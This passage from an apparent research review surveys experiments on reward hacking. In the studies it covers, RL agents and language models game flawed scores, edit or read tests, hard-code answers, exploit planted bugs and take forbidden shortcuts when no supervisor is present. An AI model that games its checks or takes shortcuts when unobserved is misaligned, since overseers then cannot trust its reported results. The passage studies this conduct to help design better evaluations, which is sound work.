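In one of the traffic tasks, cars on a ramp had to merge onto a highway. The researchers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge while slowing the other cars only slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp. The much heavier highway traffic no longer had to slow down, so the average speed rose while the people on the ramp remained stuck. A list based on the smaller networks' behaviour would not have included this.

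The number of actions did not predict where sudden changes in strategy occurred. The epidemic agent's strategy changed suddenly even though it could only raise, lower or maintain the level of social distancing. The Riverraid agents had six times as many actions and showed no such change. This is weak evidence against the size criterion because the two tasks differ in much more than their number of actions. The epidemic task is also small only if we count one day at a time, since three choices a day for 200 days allow about 10⁹⁵ sequences.

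The epidemic agent's new strategy was also not very surprising. Larger networks tightened restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This lowered the true score, which, unlike the flawed score, included the political harm of restricting people before they could see a reason for it. A public health official could easily have listed early restrictions, so a sudden change in an agent's behaviour can be a listed route.

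In Riverraid, the researchers rewarded agents for keeping a plane alive while shooting as little as possible. Some agents found a different kind of route to a high score by exploiting a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the simulation kept running. The table does not list this as a change of strategy, but it is the study's clearest example of a cause that the designers left out of their description.

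Pan and colleagues' most useful result for the size criterion comes from a traffic task. They kept the network the same size and rounded its chosen accelerations to coarser or finer steps. Finer steps enlarge the action space without changing the rest of the task. With finer steps, the true score fell, while the flawed score that the agents were trained on stayed about the same. The larger action space therefore made the outcome worse, but it did not give the agents a way to get a noticeably higher flawed score. The comparison covers only one task and reports average scores, so it does not show whether anyone had foreseen the agents' strategies.

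Better information had a similar but weaker effect in the epidemic task, where more testing for infection slightly lowered the true score. In Riverraid, where the flawed score put too little weight on smooth flying, longer training first raised the true score and then lowered it.

### Later work on ability

More recent experiments have had mixed results. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, such as writing a database or an operating system kernel. The agents could run tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests then checked the same features in combination, and the researchers measured reward hacking as the difference between the two pass rates. Nearly all the agents did very well on the visible tests, but models with higher scores on a general knowledge exam had smaller gaps.

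The two studies measure different things, so this result does not necessarily contradict Pan and colleagues. Ordinary mistakes can make a program fail the combined tests even when it passes every separate one, and weaker models make more of these mistakes. Some gaps did come from deliberate shortcuts. One agent, asked to write a compiler, instead wrote 2,900 lines that looked up memorised answers to the tests. The size of the gap doesn't show whether an agent took a shortcut like this or tried honestly and failed.

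The gap also grew with program size. Among the worst tenth of runs, it rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. This is weak evidence for size or composition as a criterion, because the longer programs were different tasks and length accounted for only about a fifth of the variation. The hidden tests do combine a program's features, but this is not open-ended composition, because it gives the agent no new actions.

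At the other extreme, *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) used tiny grid worlds that other researchers designed in 2017 to study safety problems. In one, Boat Race, the agent should complete laps of a short circuit, but it earns points for stepping onto arrow tiles in the right direction, so it can collect points by stepping on and off a single arrow. Çağatan and Zhao trained language models with between 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters, and models of every size learned to do this.

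An agent can hack its reward even in a domain with only a few squares. But Boat Race's designers built the loophole in, so the models didn't find a route the designers hadn't listed.

The trained models earned about 22 points by stepping back and forth, while a much larger model, which completed laps without this training, earned about 24. The trained models therefore had very little incentive to prefer laps, however well they explored. This may be a simpler explanation of the result than Çağatan and Zhao's, which is that the models failed to explore.

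In another grid, the agent could take a forbidden shortcut whenever no supervisor was present. Larger models did somewhat better. The hidden score for safe behaviour was near zero for the smallest models and about 25 for the largest, though the largest models' measured score was still about 15 points higher than their hidden one. The researchers ran out of budget before that training had settled.

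### Changing access to the tests

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made exploitation easy to recognise by making honest success impossible. They took existing coding tasks and changed the tests to contradict the written specification, for example by replacing a correct answer of 2 with 3. They told the models to follow the specification and stop if the tests were wrong. A model could pass only by violating the specification, so its pass rate was its cheating rate.

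OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of a set of tasks from real software projects with many files, and on 2.9 percent (3 out of 103) of a set of self-contained problems. It had a command line, a text editor and other tools for the first set but none for the second, so this comparison changes both the tasks and the tools. When the researchers varied only the tools, better tools led to more cheating on the software projects but had mixed effects on the self-contained problems.

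They also varied access to the tests while keeping the software tasks the same:

- With full access, the models could read and change the tests. This was the standard setting.
- With read-only access, cheating fell but did not disappear. It fell most for models that had mainly cheated by editing the tests.
- With hidden tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but the models also did worse on the original, honest versions of the tasks.

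This is a much cleaner test. The changes affect two of the three conditions for using a hidden layer: read-only access removes one form of influence, and hiding the tests removes most of the agent's chance to learn. The rate with hidden tests is near zero partly because a model that can't see which wrong answer a test demands will rarely guess it, even if it is trying to cheat.

The researchers knew about the tests and told the agent not to edit them. The experiment therefore varies whether the agent can reach something that affects its score, but not the other half of the criterion about omitted causes, which is whether the observer has forgotten that thing.

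### Simple games with files attached

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) took games that seem narrow, such as Wordle, Battleship and the 15-puzzle, and gave the players access to a mock file system containing planted opportunities to cheat. Depending on the game, an agent might find the answer in a file, see a bug in the game's code, read its opponent's private instructions or add text to what its opponent saw. Because the researchers had planted each opportunity, a program could record exactly when an agent used one.

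Researchers tested twelve language models on 21 games from a collection they call Hack-Verifiable TextArena. Each run consisted of three games in a row. On average, models used a planted opportunity in 17.2 percent of runs, with individual models ranging from 8.5 to 28.5 percent. The rate varied more by type of opportunity. Models exploited bugs in 34.8 percent of runs but added text to an opponent's view in only 3.8 percent.

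The planted bug in the 15-puzzle let a player swap any two neighbouring tiles, and so exchange the 14 and the 15 in one move. The proof that this exchange is impossible applies only to moves that slide a tile into the empty space.

The designers had listed all of these routes, so the rates measure how often models use known routes, not how often they discover new ones. The detectors flag only planted opportunities, and the method assumes that the original games have no bugs of their own, so an agent that found an unlisted route would appear to be playing honestly. In hide-and-seek, by contrast, Dharna and colleagues describe agents exploiting weaknesses that nobody had planted.

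In some of the flagged cases, the agent may also not have meant to cheat. Opening a file counts as cheating in these games even if the agent was only looking around, and a weak model may trigger a bug by accident. Roth and colleagues respond that models often wrote in their reasoning that they were about to exploit something, and that models that cheated once almost always cheated again.

### Finding a route and taking it

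An agent uses a route only if it finds the route and then takes it:

P(use) = P(find) × P(take, given that it has found it).

A rate of 6.5 percent could come from agents that find a route 65 percent of the time and take it in 10 percent of those cases, or from agents that find it 10 percent of the time and take it in 65 percent of those cases. The first group would be far more dangerous if something made them more willing to take the route. For judging whether a list of routes is complete, only finding matters, because a working route that isn't on the list makes it incomplete whether or not the agent uses that route.

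Training can greatly change how often a model uses shortcuts without making it much better at honest work. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models realistic tasks, such as data processing. The tasks could be solved honestly, but they also offered shortcuts, such as reading precomputed answers or skipping a required step. Exploit rates ranged from 0 percent for two Claude models to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

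DeepSeek-V3 has the same design as R1-Zero and learned from the same initial data, but it exploited the tasks in only 0.6 percent of cases. The two models completed similar shares of the tasks, 77.8 and 81.2 percent. They differ in their later training, which for R1-Zero consisted of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 were also about equally successful, at 87.9 and 88.5 percent, but o3 exploited the tasks in 11.8 percent of cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in none. The most likely explanation is that only willingness differed, but we can't be sure, because success on honest tasks doesn't measure skill at finding shortcuts.

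I would rely only on Thaman's overall rates.

The breakdown by task type includes figures as low as 0.4 percent. Each type has ten instances of six steps, so a single exploit would make the rate about 1.7 percent, and figures below that can't be simple proportions.

Differences like these make it hard to learn about ability by comparing models. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, reviewed 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety and declined to infer any general effect of scale from models' differing rates of reward hacking. Larger models usually also differ from smaller ones in training, design, and the prompts and tasks researchers give them. This objection applies less to Pan and colleagues, who changed only network size within each task, but their specialised networks may be a poor guide to language models.

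In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), 17 models were tested on 38 tasks with no instruction to cheat. They hacked the reward in 30.5 percent of attempts at tasks that involved a whole research pipeline, compared with 2.9 percent of attempts at more specific tasks. The type of task explained much more of the variation than the model did. This suggests that some feature of domains may predict exploitation, but the two types of task differ in many ways, so the result doesn't identify the feature.

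Instructions can also change how often a model takes a route it can see. In one set of impossible tasks, Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's cheating from 92 percent to 1 percent by replacing loose instructions with strict ones, without changing the tests, the tools or the model's abilities. With the strict instructions, o3 still cheated on 33 percent. On one set of software tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 percent when it could flag a faulty task for a human and stop working.

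Roth and colleagues came closest to separating the two steps. They hid the answer to a Wordle game at six levels of difficulty, from telling the model where the file was to encrypting it among many others. Two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5, read the answer every time they were told its location, but never at any harder level. At the next level, the model only had to list the contents of its starting directory to find the file. Both models could surely have done that, so they probably didn't look. Telling a model where the answer is may also imply permission to read it.

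Another approach is to question a model about its evaluator and then test whether it exploits the evaluator's weaknesses. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 0.10 on understanding of its evaluator and hacked in 8 percent of cases, while models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored 0.60 to 0.65 and hacked in 45 to 50 percent. An instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 had the highest score, 0.82, but hacked in only 48 percent of cases, less often than similar models. In this setting, models seem to need a certain level of ability to exploit the evaluator, and further training can then reduce that exploitation.

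An agent may take a route because it has learned one trick or because it pursues whatever it believes earns reward. The difference matters for unlisted routes, since a single trick is of little use in a new domain. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a test of this on two models that had learned to hack their rewards. Both were more sensitive than the original models to what they had been taught about their grader's preferences, which suggests that learning to hack can make a model more inclined to seek reward in general.

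### When honest work gets harder

Several researchers have kept the shortcut the same and made the honest task harder. Roth and colleagues cut the guesses allowed in Wordle from six to two, added disks to the Tower of Hanoi and shuffled the 15-puzzle more thoroughly. Most models cheated more as the difficulty rose. Thaman made harder versions of his tasks, with more data and tighter limits, but left the shortcuts unchanged. The typical honest solution then took 23 tool calls instead of 12, and all 13 models had higher exploit rates. The two Claude models that had never exploited the standard tasks exploited the harder ones in 1.8 and 1.2 percent of cases, although increases that small could be chance.

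ImpossibleBench found the opposite pattern, with models cheating more on tasks whose original versions were easier. This is probably because no honest solution existed, however difficult the task was. A harder task gave the models no extra reason to cheat, but they still had to understand the code well enough to cheat.

In an experiment from *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), models could learn a shortcut, which was to take the answer from a hint. They took longer to learn to exploit it when the hint required some arithmetic, such as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12.

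*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) predicts which loophole a model will learn. A small model solved mathematics problems for an AI judge that certain kinds of bad answer could fool. The prediction combines how often the judge accepts a given kind of bad answer with how often the model produces it before training. Both are necessary, because training can't reward an answer that the model never tries. In 5 of the 12 main runs, the winning loophole ranked first on neither measure. In six further runs, the researchers trained the model to give two kinds of bad answer at low rates, and the combined measure predicted the winner every time. The model exploited the judge only on hard problems, where an accepted bad answer earned about 2.6 times as much advantage in training as on easy ones.

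This is a forecast made before training, but the forecaster has to supply the list of loopholes. It ranks known loopholes and assigns no probability to one that nobody has described.

### Agents told to exploit

If researchers tell an agent to cheat, its willingness matters much less, and the result mostly measures its ability to find ways to cheat. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) told three leading models to cheat on 1,968 computer tasks. The models saw each task but not the code that checked their work. They found ways to pass 323 of the tasks (16 percent) without doing the work, and many of these tasks had several independent weaknesses.

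Information made a difference here too. On two occasions in one task, models that could read the checking code used a particular method to inflate their score. No model used it in 49 attempts without the code, although the method did not strictly require seeing the code. An observer relying on those 49 attempts would have left it off the list.

The researchers used one copy of a weaker model, Gemini 3 Flash, to search for exploits while another copy repaired the checks. They then told a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to attack the repaired checks without seeing the code. They also gave it published exploits to copy. The table shows how often its attacks succeeded.

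| Tasks | Own exploits, before repair | Own exploits, after repair | Published exploits, before repair | Published exploits, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench (fast code for graphics processors) | 76% | 0% | 62% | 0% |
| Terminal Bench (varied work at a command line) | 39% | 17% | 50% | 39% |

This is close to the test for unlisted routes. The routes that the weaker model found serve as the list, the repairs close those routes, and a stronger agent then attacks. On KernelBench the stronger agent had no success, which shows that a weaker searcher with better information can sometimes prepare for a stronger one. On Terminal Bench the stronger agent still succeeded in 17 percent of attacks.

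Some of that 17 percent may come from routes that the weaker model had found but failed to block. Many published exploits still worked, so the stronger model may also have used already known methods. Counting unlisted routes would require comparing each successful attack with a list made before the test. The higher success rate with published exploits suggests that the stronger model missed some working routes.

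The contrast between the two sets of tasks fits the criterion about causes left out. The KernelBench tasks all share one checking program, while the Terminal Bench tasks have different tests and let the agent alter much of the computer it works on. But the subjects and the repair process also differed, so the contrast is only suggestive.

### The criteria that nobody has isolated

These are the most controlled comparisons, with the criterion that each one bears on:

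| Experiment | What the researchers changed | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | How finely an agent could set its acceleration | Size |
| Zhong and colleagues, impossible tasks | Whether models could read or edit the tests | Causes left out |
| Roth and colleagues | How hard it was to find a planted answer | Causes left out |
| Thaman | File access and the strictness of checks | Causes left out |
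| Zhong and colleagues, agents told to exploit | Whether the attacker could read the checking code | Causes left out |

In Thaman's experiment, restricting file access alone cut the average exploit rate from 6.5 to 4.1 percent. Adding the other protections lowered it to 0.8 percent, with almost no loss of honest success. Like the other experiments on access, this is good evidence that an agent's connections to its score affect how often it exploits them. But the researchers knew about the connections they changed. To test the full criterion, they would have to compare an observer whose model included a connection with one whose model left it out.

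None of the experiments isolates the criterion that a domain's rules are not fully known. Changing an agent's surroundings can't isolate it, because the criterion concerns what the observer knows. Researchers could instead ask two teams to list the routes open to the same agent in the same simulation, giving one team all the rules and the other only some of them. If both teams missed the same routes, incomplete knowledge of the rules would not have been the obstacle.

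Nobody has isolated the effect of open-ended composition either. Thaman linked tasks into chains in which each step used the results of earlier ones, and exploit rates rose sharply once a chain had five steps. But the fifth step was also the first that an agent couldn't check for itself, and Thaman attributes the rise to that. Roth and colleagues let models remember earlier games, which helped them reuse a trick but gave them no new actions. A proper test would let one group of agents keep the tools they make, delete the other group's tools after each task, and count the routes each group finds that aren't on a list written beforehand.
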